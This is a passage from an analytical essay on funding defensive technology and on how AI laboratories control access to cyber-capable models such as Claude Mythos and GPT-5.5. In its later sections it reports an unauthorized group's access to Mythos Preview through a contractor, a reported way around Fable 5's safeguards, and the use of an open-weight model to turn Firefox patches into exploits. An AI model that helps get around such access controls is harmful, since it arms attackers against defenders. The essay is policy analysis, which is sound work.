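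|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70 | 30 | 0.70 | −20B | −200B |
| One | 56 | 9 | 0.86 | +29B | −25B |
| Two | 45 | 2.7 | 0.94 | +37B | +21B |
| Three | 36 | 0.8 | 0.98 | +33B | +29B |

When H is three times B, adding a third review does more harm than good, because it turns away nine defensive projects to stop about two that are not defensive.

H is an average, so a rare disaster can dominate it. If 99 of every 100 mistakes do harm equal to B, but the hundredth does 1,000 times as much, H is about 11B and p must exceed about 0.92. A funder who considers only the typical mistake would require p to exceed only 0.5.

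The 70% could also fall. Sandberg observes that academic research follows money readily, perhaps too readily. If a funder advertises money for defensive work, some applicants will redescribe what they were already doing as defensive. If the share of truly defensive proposals fell to 50%, passing one review would raise p only to 0.73, which is too low even when H is three times B.

These rates are invented. A funder could estimate its own by asking reviewers to classify old proposals with known outcomes, though the reviewers might recognize the famous ones.

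### Second opinions

Reviewers are seldom independent. They usually read the same application, written by an applicant who wants the money, and they often trained in the same field. Suppose the second reviewer copies the first reviewer's verdict half the time and judges independently otherwise. Two passes then give a p of 0.896 instead of 0.94, just below the 0.9 needed when H is nine times B.

Giving reviewers different questions probably helps more than adding reviewers. For Singapore's contact-tracing app, a criminal lawyer would have been more useful than a second epidemiologist. Nielsen also favors diverse assessors, and worries that funders are already paying for protective technology without a good definition of it, and that this could create more problems than it solves.

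### Counting only what the grant changes

B and H should include only the effects that the grant brings forward. If a tool would prevent $10 million of damage a year and would arrive in five years anyway, a grant that delivers it in three is worth $20 million, no matter how long people use the tool.

If the grant speeds up the benefit and the harm equally, the required p stays the same, but the smaller gain may no longer justify the cost. The grant often affects one more than the other. For example, criminals may be about to get a capability from somewhere else, while nobody else would pay to provide it to hospitals. Suppose H is nine times B in total, but the grant is responsible for all of the benefit and only a tenth of the harm. The required p then falls from 0.9 to 0.47.

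In 2025, the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) called off a competition for £18 million in research funding for this kind of reason, shortly before applications closed. The competition was part of ARIA's Safeguarded AI program, which looks for ways to give mathematical guarantees about how AI systems behave. ARIA's *Funding opportunities* describes a plan to pay up to five teams a total of £1 million to write proposals over three and a half months, then give the £18 million to one nonprofit group to do the research.

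In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), program director David Dalrymple explains that AI had improved faster than expected, so many of the capabilities the grant winner would have developed now seemed likely to arrive soon "by default." He already thought ARIA would probably select nobody. The grant would now have made much less difference, even though the work was just as protective as before.

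ARIA put more effort into tools for proving that software is secure, starting with a firewall for connections such as those between power stations. Dalrymple expects AI companies to train new models on these tools and considers this good for both sides, because better models would make the tools more useful. The training would also improve the models' general reasoning, so applying the rule strictly would mean counting some of that effect in H.

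### What the funders look for

Entrepreneur First, a London company that backs people before they start a business, set up a program for defensive acceleration in 2024. Clifford (2024), in *Introducing def/acc at EF*, defined the idea as building technology to protect people from the biggest threats, including pandemics, cybercrime, powerful AI and nuclear war. Teams that won investment would get $125,000 for 8% of the company and another $125,000 at a price to be settled later.

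Clifford called better defensive technology "close to a free lunch" and gave missile defense as an example, although a missile shield can make a first strike more attractive. The program's guiding questions were about which dangers need better tools. One was what governments will need to fight terrorists, which a surveillance company could answer very well. Entrepreneur First also chose most participants before they had a product, so it could judge little except their intentions.

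Buterin has a stricter test, which also excludes technologies that concentrate power. His charitable fund, Balvi, began in 2022 with about $100 million in cryptocurrency that had been returned from an earlier donation for Covid relief in India. CoinGape reports that Balvi gave an early grant of $2.5 million to a group developing open-source Covid vaccines. It also gave $15 million for an institute at the University of California, San Diego, that studies airborne disease, according to Millionminer (2023). MEXC's *Vitalik Backs PopVax's Open-Source COVID Vaccine Push* (2026) reports that by March 2026, another open-source Covid vaccine funded by Balvi was heading for clinical trials in Australia.

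These grants fit Buterin's test well, because any country can use an open vaccine recipe and cleaner air protects whoever breathes it. Open publication suits them because an attacker gains little from either. It would be the worst choice for a project that turned out to be dangerous, since nobody can take back a published design.

Buterin has also proposed a way to divide money among many projects. People are bad at judging absolute value. In one study, participants offered about $80 to save birds whether the number was 2,000 or 200,000. Buterin would therefore ask jurors which of two projects contributed more to a given outcome, and by how much. Each juror would answer only a small random sample of the questions, and competing AI models would fill in the rest. This should produce better rankings of usefulness, but a juror comparing two vaccine projects has no reason to mention that one publishes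 hazardous data. A funder could add another comparison, such as which project would do more harm if its work were stolen.

Coefficient Giving, the foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy, expected to direct more than $100 million to biosecurity in 2026. Its *Request for Proposals* (2026) lists stopping diseases from spreading, safeguards and governance for risky technology, policy work, and training people for the field as its four priorities. Many of its examples are hard to misuse, such as stockpiled masks and room filters made from household fabric. Others need more care, such as a test of whether AI models can help experts create novel dangerous pathogens, because a detailed positive result might interest an attacker.

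Coefficient Giving lists untargeted sequencing for early warning as a lower priority and says it is much less likely to fund such proposals. Wastewater sequencing is among the clearest cases of a defensive technology, so a foundation can accept the label and still decide that its money will do more elsewhere. Applicants first submit at most 500 words, and staff may help the selected ones adjust their plans during an investigation of one to two months. That is a good time to redesign a risky project because nobody has built anything yet.

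The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, plans to spend the most. Zaremba wrote in *Resilience in the age of AI* (2026) that the foundation was finalizing more than $130 million in grants for work on biological threats, cybersecurity, the safety of AI models, and AI's effects on young people. The foundation expects to spend more than $1 billion across its programs over the next year, and eventually $25 billion on this work and medical research combined.

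Zaremba prefers biological defenses that work against any pathogen, which makes sense when nobody knows which one an attacker will choose. In cybersecurity, the money is meant largely for organizations that can't afford to keep up, which are also the most likely to leave known flaws unrepaired. But the foundation owns a large stake in OpenAI, so it has a financial interest in which AI risks people take seriously and which remedies they consider sufficient.

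Governments and companies also fund this work together. Britain put £100 million into an AI biosecurity laboratory in October 2026, according to *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stan, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic promised up to £200 million more in credits and access to their models.

Most of these funders choose projects by the danger each project addresses. This resembles testing whether a technology reduces a named risk, a test that even plate readers and missile shields pass. Staff may ask about misuse in private, but rejections rarely become public, so outsiders can't tell how often a funder turns down a project because it might help an attacker.

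### American review of risky pathogen research

The American government has the longest official experience with such judgments, from reviewing research that could make pathogens more dangerous. In 2011, two laboratories reported making a bird flu virus spread through the air between ferrets. The government responded in 2012 with a policy covering 15 pathogens and toxins and seven kinds of experiment. It paused funding for some research on influenza, SARS and MERS in 2014, then replaced the pause in 2017 with a special review by the health department.

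In the first four years, only three projects reached that review. Either very little research was dangerous enough, or the funding agencies, which decided what to refer, referred too little. We can't tell which from the count alone. But the expert panel had little effect on the system's accuracy, because almost every decision came earlier.

A broader policy, written in 2024, set two categories of research. Institutions would oversee experiments of concern on a long list of pathogens, and the funding department would also review work that might create a more dangerous pandemic pathogen. In May 2025, the day before the policy was due to take effect, President Trump ordered agencies to suspend what the order called dangerous gain-of-function research and to write new rules.

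The United States Government (2026) issued those rules in July 2026. They divide the research they cover into four groups:

| Research | Federal funding |
|---|---|
| Aims at, achieves or has a "substantial risk" of one of seven dangerous outcomes, with serious consequences for society | Prohibited |
| "Could potentially" lead to such an outcome and such consequences | Allowed if an independent body finds that it is not in the prohibited group |
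| Takes place in a country of concern, or abroad under an institution or person of concern | Prohibited |
| Could pose a threat and takes place in a country with inadequate oversight | Allowed after a risk assessment |

The seven outcomes include making a pathogen more transmissible, making it resistant to treatment, and recreating an extinct one. *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026) explains that the earlier rules relied on a limited list of pathogens, while the new ones focus on what the research could lead to. The new rules therefore cover things nobody has discovered yet, as the chemical weapons committee's 1932 definition did.

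The drawback is that scientists must now judge probabilities. A project with a "substantial risk" of a dangerous outcome gets no funding, while one that "could potentially" lead to it can go to review. Neither phrase has a numerical definition. A 1% chance might be far too high for a virus that could kill millions, while 30% might be acceptable for a crop disease that farmers can easily treat.

ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, a summary from the federal health preparedness agency, describes the rules as "a single, clear standard," but many scientists disagree. Even some who favor tighter regulation fear that the vague wording will make the rules harder to follow, according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026). A September 2026 article on the Chinese site Huxiu quotes the Stanford epidemiologist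 Marc Lipsitch, a longtime supporter of stricter oversight, as saying the policy could be too lax or too strict. The immunologist Gigi Gronvall thinks the policy is meant to discourage all research on infectious disease. The article also reports that 40 projects suspended in 2025 remain suspended, about half of them on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable.

The best argument for an outright ban is that H can be too large for any realistic review. If a mistake would do 1,000 times as much harm as a success would do good, p must exceed 0.999, and no panel is that reliable. This argument is much stronger for banning a few experiments with potential pandemic viruses than for suspending tuberculosis research. Allen Segal of the American Society for Microbiology argues in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* that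 the government should invest in safer facilities and training instead of prohibiting useful work. Better facilities would reduce accidents, but they would not stop someone from misusing published results.

Under the new rules, the lead scientist still makes the first classification, by stating in writing whether a project might belong in one of the dangerous groups. The scientist's institution and the funding agency must check this, and the independent body may audit up to 25% of the negative answers each year. If all of them miss 40 dangerous projects, an audit at the 25% limit would examine only about ten of those on average. A scientist who reports a possible danger faces a review that should take up to 90 days, while one who fails to recognize and report prohibited work can lose federal funding for up to five years. Cautious researchers may therefore avoid whole subjects, as Gronvall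 fears.

The rules also leave out most research done only on computers, including the design of new biological agents. Agencies have until mid-January 2027 to write detailed guidance, and the 2025 suspensions stay in force until the guidance and the review body are ready.

### Deciding more than once

The new American rules require scientists to keep reassessing their projects after the initial classification. If the work may have entered the prohibited group, they must stop immediately and tell the funding agency within 24 hours. Institutions must recheck approved projects at least once a year.

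| Method | How it helps | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| One-time label | It is cheap and can stop a project before it starts | The owner, the use or the threat changes later |
| Staged funding | Early results raise or lower p before most of the money is spent | The early work already does the harm, or someone else pays for the rest |
| Publication conditions | They lower H by keeping dangerous details from outsiders | An insider misuses the details, or another group rediscovers them |
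| Stopping rules | They limit how long harm can build up | Nobody measures the warning sign or reports it |

Suppose a project has passed one review, so p is 0.86, and the funder pays for a small trial. If 90% of defensive projects do well in such a trial and only 10% of the others do, success raises p to 0.98. That is enough even if H is 50 times B. A trial can be this informative because it tests the technology itself, whereas most reviewers see only a plan.

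Staging works best when the danger comes from large-scale use, as with a camera network that starts in one town. It works badly for research that identifies dangerous viruses, because the first stage could produce the hazardous result. Staging also depends on how much of the money the funder provides. ARIA could end the £18 million project by withdrawing, but an investor with 8% of a growing company usually can't stop it from selling to a new customer.

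Publication conditions can make a project acceptable without making anyone more confident that it is defensive. A project with a p of 0.86 and an H of nine times B fails the test, because the required p is 0.9. If 70% of the harm would come from outsiders reading the results, restricting access cuts H to 2.7 times the original B. If the restriction also reduces the benefit by a fifth, because fewer defenders see the results, the required p falls to 2.7/(2.7 + 0.8), or 0.77, and the project passes.

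Most stopping rules lack an exact threshold, and even one that has it can be weak if it relies on the grantee to report its own violation. An American grant to the nonprofit EcoHealth Alliance had such a rule. In 2016 the National Institutes of Health let EcoHealth continue experiments with altered bat coronaviruses at a laboratory in Wuhan, provided that it stopped and reported at once if any altered virus grew more than ten times as well as the original. In 2021 the agency said that EcoHealth had failed to report such a result immediately, but also that the viruses were too distantly related to the Covid virus to have become it. EcoHealth replied that it had reported the data in its 2018 progress report.

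Funders also need to remember that they can end a project early. Dalrymple had expected to select no winner, but had not considered ending the competition early until a colleague at ARIA suggested it. If funders write down in advance which results would end a project, they can stop it more easily, and disappointed applicants will find it harder to claim that the rules were changed.

### One willing funder

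Sandberg points out that a good protective project needs only one willing funder, but so does a harmful one that looks protective. Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Sandberg call the problem with harmful projects the unilateralist's curse, because the most optimistic funder decides for everyone whether the project goes ahead.

The review from the start of this section, which passes 80% of defensive projects and 30% of others, illustrates both effects. Suppose applicants can go from one funder to the next, and each funder judges independently:

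| Funders available | Defensive projects that find money | Other projects that find money | p for a project that finds money |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 30% | 0.86 |
| 2 | 96% | 51% | 0.81 |
| 3 | 99% | 66% | 0.78 |
| 10 | Nearly 100% | 97% | 0.71 |

With ten funders, almost every project gets funded, and a funded project is hardly more likely to be defensive than one chosen at random from the applications. Yet each funder might believe that its review had raised p to 0.86. In practice, applicants rarely approach ten funders, and funders often share opinions, so the table overstates both the benefit and the danger.

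Funders could correct much of this by telling one another whom they have turned down and why. If a funder approves a project and then learns that one equally good reviewer rejected it, p should fall from 0.86 to 0.64. The reason for the rejection matters because a rejection for high cost or poor management is not evidence that the project would help attackers.

Sandberg's argument is therefore strongest for projects such as masks and air filters, where a mistake mostly wastes money. When work could produce a dangerous pathogen or a method of attack that many people could use, a funder should treat another funder's refusal to support it as a reason to stop and find out what it missed.

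Funders can do more to speed up a good technology by paying for it than to slow a harmful one by refusing to. In 1996 the United States banned federal funding for research that creates or destroys human embryos. Private donors and several states paid for embryonic stem cell research instead, and the field continued. Refusal is more effective when the work needs a facility that only one or two governments could afford, but much software and a growing share of biology don't need such facilities.

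## Can AI laboratories use the distinction?

AI laboratories can use the distinction to decide who gets a capability and when, but not to label a whole model. A funder judges one project at a time, whereas a laboratory releases a general-purpose model that can repair a hospital's software, break into that software and translate the hospital's leaflets.

Even a single request can be impossible to classify. OpenAI gives the example of a user who asks its GPT-5.5 model for code that demonstrates a publicly known flaw in React, which many websites use. Like other exploits, such code is useful to both defenders and attackers. By default, GPT-5.5 refuses and suggests that the user apply for authorization, but it can help users whom OpenAI has approved for security work.

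### Restrict the capability or judge the use?

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose spreading dangerous AI capabilities that favor defense and restricting those that favor catastrophic attack. Help with making pathogens more dangerous is a clear case for restriction, since one release could kill millions before anyone had a vaccine.

A rival view is that a model is neutral until someone deploys it. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor came close to this view in 2024, when they argued that safety is not a property of a model. A model asked to write a polite email with a link to click has no information about whether the link leads to a sale or a theft. They would put most of the protection outside the model, for instance in email filters.

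That is convincing for phishing, where each success does limited harm and other defenses exist, but much less so when one success could be catastrophic. Suppose a model's help with virology is worth $1,000 to each of 10,000 honest researchers, or $10 million in all, and a pandemic would cost $10 trillion. The help does more harm than good if it adds more than a one-in-a-million chance of a pandemic, even though nearly everyone uses it well.

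The rule in *Superintelligence Strategy* works for individual capabilities, and a laboratory can apply it within a single model by blocking some biology answers and allowing the rest. The rule does not clearly classify the ability to find software flaws, which may help either attackers or defenders, depending on how well each side searches and how fast defenders make repairs. Laboratories had to act on this capability in 2026, and they did so mainly by choosing who could use it.

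### Differential access

Differential access means giving defenders a capability earlier, or in a stronger form, than everyone else. In 2025, policy researchers published a detailed method for doing this with AI models that are good at cybersecurity. The developer goes through six steps:

1. Assess what the model can do for attackers and defenders, including what others could build on top of it.
2. Choose a goal, such as reducing flaws in widely used free software.
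3. Pick defenders according to how much society depends on them and whether they can use the model securely.
4. Decide how open access should be.
5. Plan how to get the chosen defenders to adopt the model.
6. Set up the technical controls, such as identity checks, limits on what each user can do, and monitoring.

The fourth step offers three levels of access. A developer can promote a low-risk capability to everyone, manage access to a riskier one, or deny the most dangerous to all but a few. The researchers illustrate the method with four schemes:

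| Who gets access | What they get | Main control |
|---|---|---|
| Many startups and security vendors that protect critical infrastructure | Early use of models to detect threats and find badly configured systems | Few restrictions; financial incentives to take part |
| Many independent security researchers | Dual-use abilities, such as generating exploits | Authorization and monitoring of each user |
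| A small group of defenders whom many others rely on | New capabilities, for rapid experiments | Membership by invitation |
| Almost nobody except the operator, which could be a government | A system able to imitate an attack by a hostile state | The operator runs the tests and gives others the results |

The last scheme avoids much of the problem with penetration-testing tools, because a water company can learn where it is vulnerable without having the tool itself. It also suits organizations too small to use an advanced model safely. But everyone would have to trust the operator with an extremely powerful weapon.

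One large advantage of classifying users instead of technologies is that the developer can correct a mistake. If an approved user turns out to be a criminal, the developer can close the account. This works only while the model stays on the developer's computers. Once a developer publishes an open-weight model, anyone can download and run it, and nobody can withdraw it.

The method's first step still requires the developer to estimate how much a capability would help each side, but the developer can act on a much rougher estimate. It is easier to defend the claim that a model is too dangerous to give to everyone but useful to fifty particular companies than the claim that it will reduce total harm.

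### Project Glasswing

Anthropic tried something close to this in April 2026. It said that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The company kept the model from the public and offered it to selected defenders through Project Glasswing. According to Constellation Research's *Anthropic launches Project Glasswing, Claude Mythos Preview in AI cybersecurity push* (2026), the launch partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Cisco, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation and Microsoft. More than 40 other organizations got access.

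Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), published on May 22, reports that the company and about 50 partners had already found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them serious.

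Anthropic also searched more than 1,000 open-source projects itself. The number of serious flaws fell sharply at each stage between finding and fixing:

| Stage, by May 22, 2026 | High- or critical-severity flaws |
|---|---|
| The model's own estimate | 6,202 |
| Of these, checked by people | 1,752 |
| Of those checked, confirmed as this serious | 1,094 |
| Reported to the people who maintain the software | 530 |
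| Of those reported, repaired | 75 |

Maintainers had repaired 14% of the serious flaws reported to them. Better searching on both sides can make an organization safer only if it repairs more than half. Anthropic expected many more repairs because most of the reports were recent, and it thought its count missed some unannounced repairs. But some maintainers, many of them volunteers, had asked the company to slow down. Companies fixing their own code did much better. Customers of another Anthropic product used a weaker public model to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks.

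The open-source figures looked worse by autumn. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted 37,966 findings in Anthropic's public record, of which Anthropic had made 7,349 public and marked 217 as fixed. Only 15 of those fixes had come since September, while Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings. At that pace, maintainers would need about 80 years to fix the findings already public. This is so slow that probably either the record misses many repairs or maintainers consider many of the findings unimportant. The maintainers of curl, a program for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports.

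VulnCheck sells information about vulnerabilities, so it has some interest in how people judge a rival source. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, covered VulnCheck's count under a headline that overstates the evidence. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing* that outsiders can measure only the open-source part of the program. When Microsoft or Cisco finds a flaw in its own product and quietly repairs it, the public record doesn't change. That probably explains most of the difference between VulnCheck's total and the at least 129,000 verified flaws reported in The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026).

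Anthropic's control over access appears to have failed early. Fortune (2026) cited a Bloomberg report that an unauthorized group had been using Mythos Preview since its release, with help from someone who worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group reportedly did not use it for attacks. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through a supplier.

Leaks get more likely as a program grows. If each organization with access has a 1% chance per year of letting an outsider in, the chance of at least one leak in a year is about 40% with 50 organizations and 87% with 200. In June, Anthropic announced that it would add about 150 organizations to the original 50, though each had to meet security requirements first. A leaked account is less serious than a stolen copy of the model, because the company can close the account once it notices the leak.

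### OpenAI's levels of access

OpenAI argued for giving far more defenders access. In a statement quoted in Nextgov/FCW's *OpenAI makes frontier model available to critical cyber defenders* (2026), it criticized restricting advanced capabilities to "a very small group of approved partners." Its program, Trusted Access for Cyber, loosens a model's safeguards in stages as OpenAI learns more about the user. *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) announced the most permissive level in May as a limited preview.

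| Level | Intended work | Control |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 by default | General use | Standard safeguards |
| GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access | Reviewing code, analyzing malicious software, checking repairs | Approval for defensive work on systems the user may test |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | Penetration testing and simulated attacks | Stronger identity checks and control of each account |

These levels classify both the user and the use. A hospital's security team might qualify to check repairs but not to simulate attacks. In June, OpenAI also let approved security vendors build the model into services for their customers, according to Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026). A small firm can then benefit without applying, as in the scheme where an operator runs the tests.

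The two companies' policies have since become more similar. By October, Anthropic had merged Glasswing with a separate program for verified security professionals and created three levels of its own, Todd reported in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*.

OpenAI applied the same approach to biology with Rosalind Biodefense, which gives selected developers and government partners free use of GPT-Rosalind, a life-sciences research model. OpenAI calls the purpose defensive acceleration, using Buterin's term. Its *Rosalind Biodefense Program* invites proposals on disease surveillance, epidemic modeling, medical countermeasures, and protection that does not rely on drugs. The Decoder's *OpenAI is giving away its life sciences AI model* gives early-warning systems, diagnostics, and vaccines as examples.

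Some of those uses are riskier than others. Work on wastewater testing carries little risk of misuse, but a model that helps design a vaccine may have to reason about how a virus escapes immunity, so vetting the developer matters much more for vaccine design. The program's success will also be harder to measure than Glasswing's, because nobody can count the epidemics it prevented the way VulnCheck counts repairs.

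### When the government chooses the users

The American government began making some of these decisions itself in June 2026. President Trump's executive order of June 2 set up a voluntary framework for advanced models and expressly did not authorize mandatory licensing. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls against two newer Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Fable 5 was open to the public with strong safeguards.

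Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the directive barred all foreign nationals from using the models, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. To comply, the company switched both models off for everyone. Nationality is a poor way to tell defenders from attackers. As written, the directive would have barred a German hospital's security team but not an American ransomware gang.

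The government did not explain the danger in its letter. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards, which was essentially to ask the model to read some code and fix any flaws in it. The company said the flaws found this way were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them too. Anthropic had an interest in getting its product back, but if its account is accurate, the government treated one of the most ordinary defensive requests as evidence of an offensive capability. Anthropic restored access on July 1.

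Before OpenAI released GPT-5.6, two White House offices asked the company to give the model only to partners the government approved, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), which called this the first such request before a launch. OpenAI complied, and its preview included around 20 companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). But the company wrote that such a process should not become "the long-term default," as quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI launches a limited preview of GPT-5.6*. In July, the administration cleared a broad release.

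Two think tanks with different politics call the result a licensing system. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argues that the voluntary order had made approval mandatory in practice. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, the Center for American Progress accepts that a government may sometimes need to block a dangerous model, but wants Congress to require disclosure and court review. It warns that an administration could secretly treat one political party as a trusted partner but not the other.

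That example is hypothetical, but the worry is reasonable because the administration finalized its framework in August without publishing it. Conner (2026) notes in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders still did not know which models it covered. Whoever classifies the users gains power over them, so a program can pass Buterin's test of favoring defense but fail his test of not concentrating power. A laboratory that chooses its own partners raises the same problem on a smaller scale, although a rejected applicant can try a competitor.

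### How long is the head start?

Defenders have a head start only until attackers can get a similar model elsewhere. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Lee and Barry (2026) compared models' scores on cybersecurity tests. They found that the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the best closed models of six to seven months earlier.

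Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) reached a similar figure. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated the gap in July at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. Its *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) then found that an open-weight model published in November had caught up, at least on three simulated networks, with a leading model from June, about five months earlier.

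The only measured repair time is much shorter. Anthropic reported that a serious flaw found by Mythos Preview took two weeks to patch on average. But maintainers had repaired only 75 of 530 such flaws in open-source software when it published that figure, and the repairs that were already finished were probably the easy ones. Someone must also confirm the flaw first, and users must install the repair afterward. A rough comparison, with invented figures for everything except the two weeks, looks like this:

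| Step | Company with its own security team | Volunteer project with slow users |
|---|---|---|
| Find and confirm the flaws | 1 month | 2 months |
| Write the repairs | 2 weeks | 3 months |
| Get the repairs installed | 2 weeks | 6 months |
| Total | 2 months | 11 months |
| With a head start of 6.5 months | 4.5 months to spare | 4.5 months late |

A six-month head start is therefore plenty for a company like Mozilla but far too short for much of the software that others depend on. Defenders admitted later get less time. The organizations that Anthropic added in June started about eight weeks after the first partners, so they missed roughly a third of the head start.

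A repair can also help attackers before it protects anyone. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Ament, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) describes using GLM-5.3 to turn Firefox repairs into working attacks after the repairs were public but before they reached users. This cost roughly $1,000 for each of six releases. An attacker who can read the repair does not need a model good enough to find the flaw, so the six-month gap offers little protection at this stage, and delivering updates faster would help more than lengthening that gap.

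A single laboratory also cannot control how long the gap lasts. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to the public, with safeguards, about two weeks after Glasswing began, and AISI counts both GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview among the largest jumps it has seen on long offensive tasks. Open-weight models offer even less protection against misuse. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, refused none of the offensive cybersecurity tasks in a test by the nonprofit SaferAI.

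*Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) concluded in June that limited releases no longer mattered much. That seems too strong, because a flaw that Mozilla repaired in April is no use to an attacker who downloads a capable model in November. The argument works better against long restrictions. After about half a year, a restriction mostly affects defenders, because attackers can use a similar model.

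It is too early to say whether the first head start was long enough. In October 2026, companies and researchers disclosed so many critical vulnerabilities that some people called the month "Black October." Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, discusses reports that emergency responders were under strain, and reads this as a sign that the system was working. A wave of disclosures could mean that defenders were finding flaws first or that attackers were catching up. VulnCheck traced 442 catalogued vulnerabilities to Anthropic and knew of only two that anyone had exploited.

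### Who pays for the restrictions?

Most defenders are outside these programs. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says that hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and maintainers will probably need the most advanced tools. Glasswing included about 200 organizations, at most one in a thousand of those defenders.

The exclusion is less harmful than that ratio suggests, because Anthropic chose organizations whose software many others use. It estimated that a major attack on most of the new partners could affect more than 100 million people. When Apple fixes its phone software, its customers benefit even if they don't know Glasswing exists. But Apple can't fix a program that a town's water utility commissioned twenty years ago, and the utility is unlikely to be among the first partners a laboratory chooses.

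Choosing the most important defenders also means choosing the biggest companies. The launch partners included CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, which sell security products, so a small competitor lacked a tool that its largest rivals were using. Amazon and Google, also among the companies admitted, are major investors in Anthropic. Anthropic had good security reasons to admit all of these companies, and would probably have picked most of them even without a business interest. But outsiders can't easily tell whether a company was chosen for security or business reasons, and a published standard for admission would help.

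Safeguards also hinder honest users who have no special access. Anthropic acknowledges that many users found Fable 5's restrictions too broad. As with scanning for abuse images, even a fairly accurate filter mostly stops innocent people when attackers are rare. If 100 of every 100,000 security requests come from attackers, and a filter blocks 95% of those and 5% of the honest ones, it blocks 95 requests from attackers and 4,995 from honest users.

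Checking identities reduces these mistakes. If four-fifths of the honest requests came from verified users whom the filter let through, it would block only 999 defenders. The remaining fifth would include students, volunteers and researchers in countries where the company can't easily check documents. Some of them find flaws that large companies miss. An attacker with a stolen verified account would get past the filter more easily than they would.
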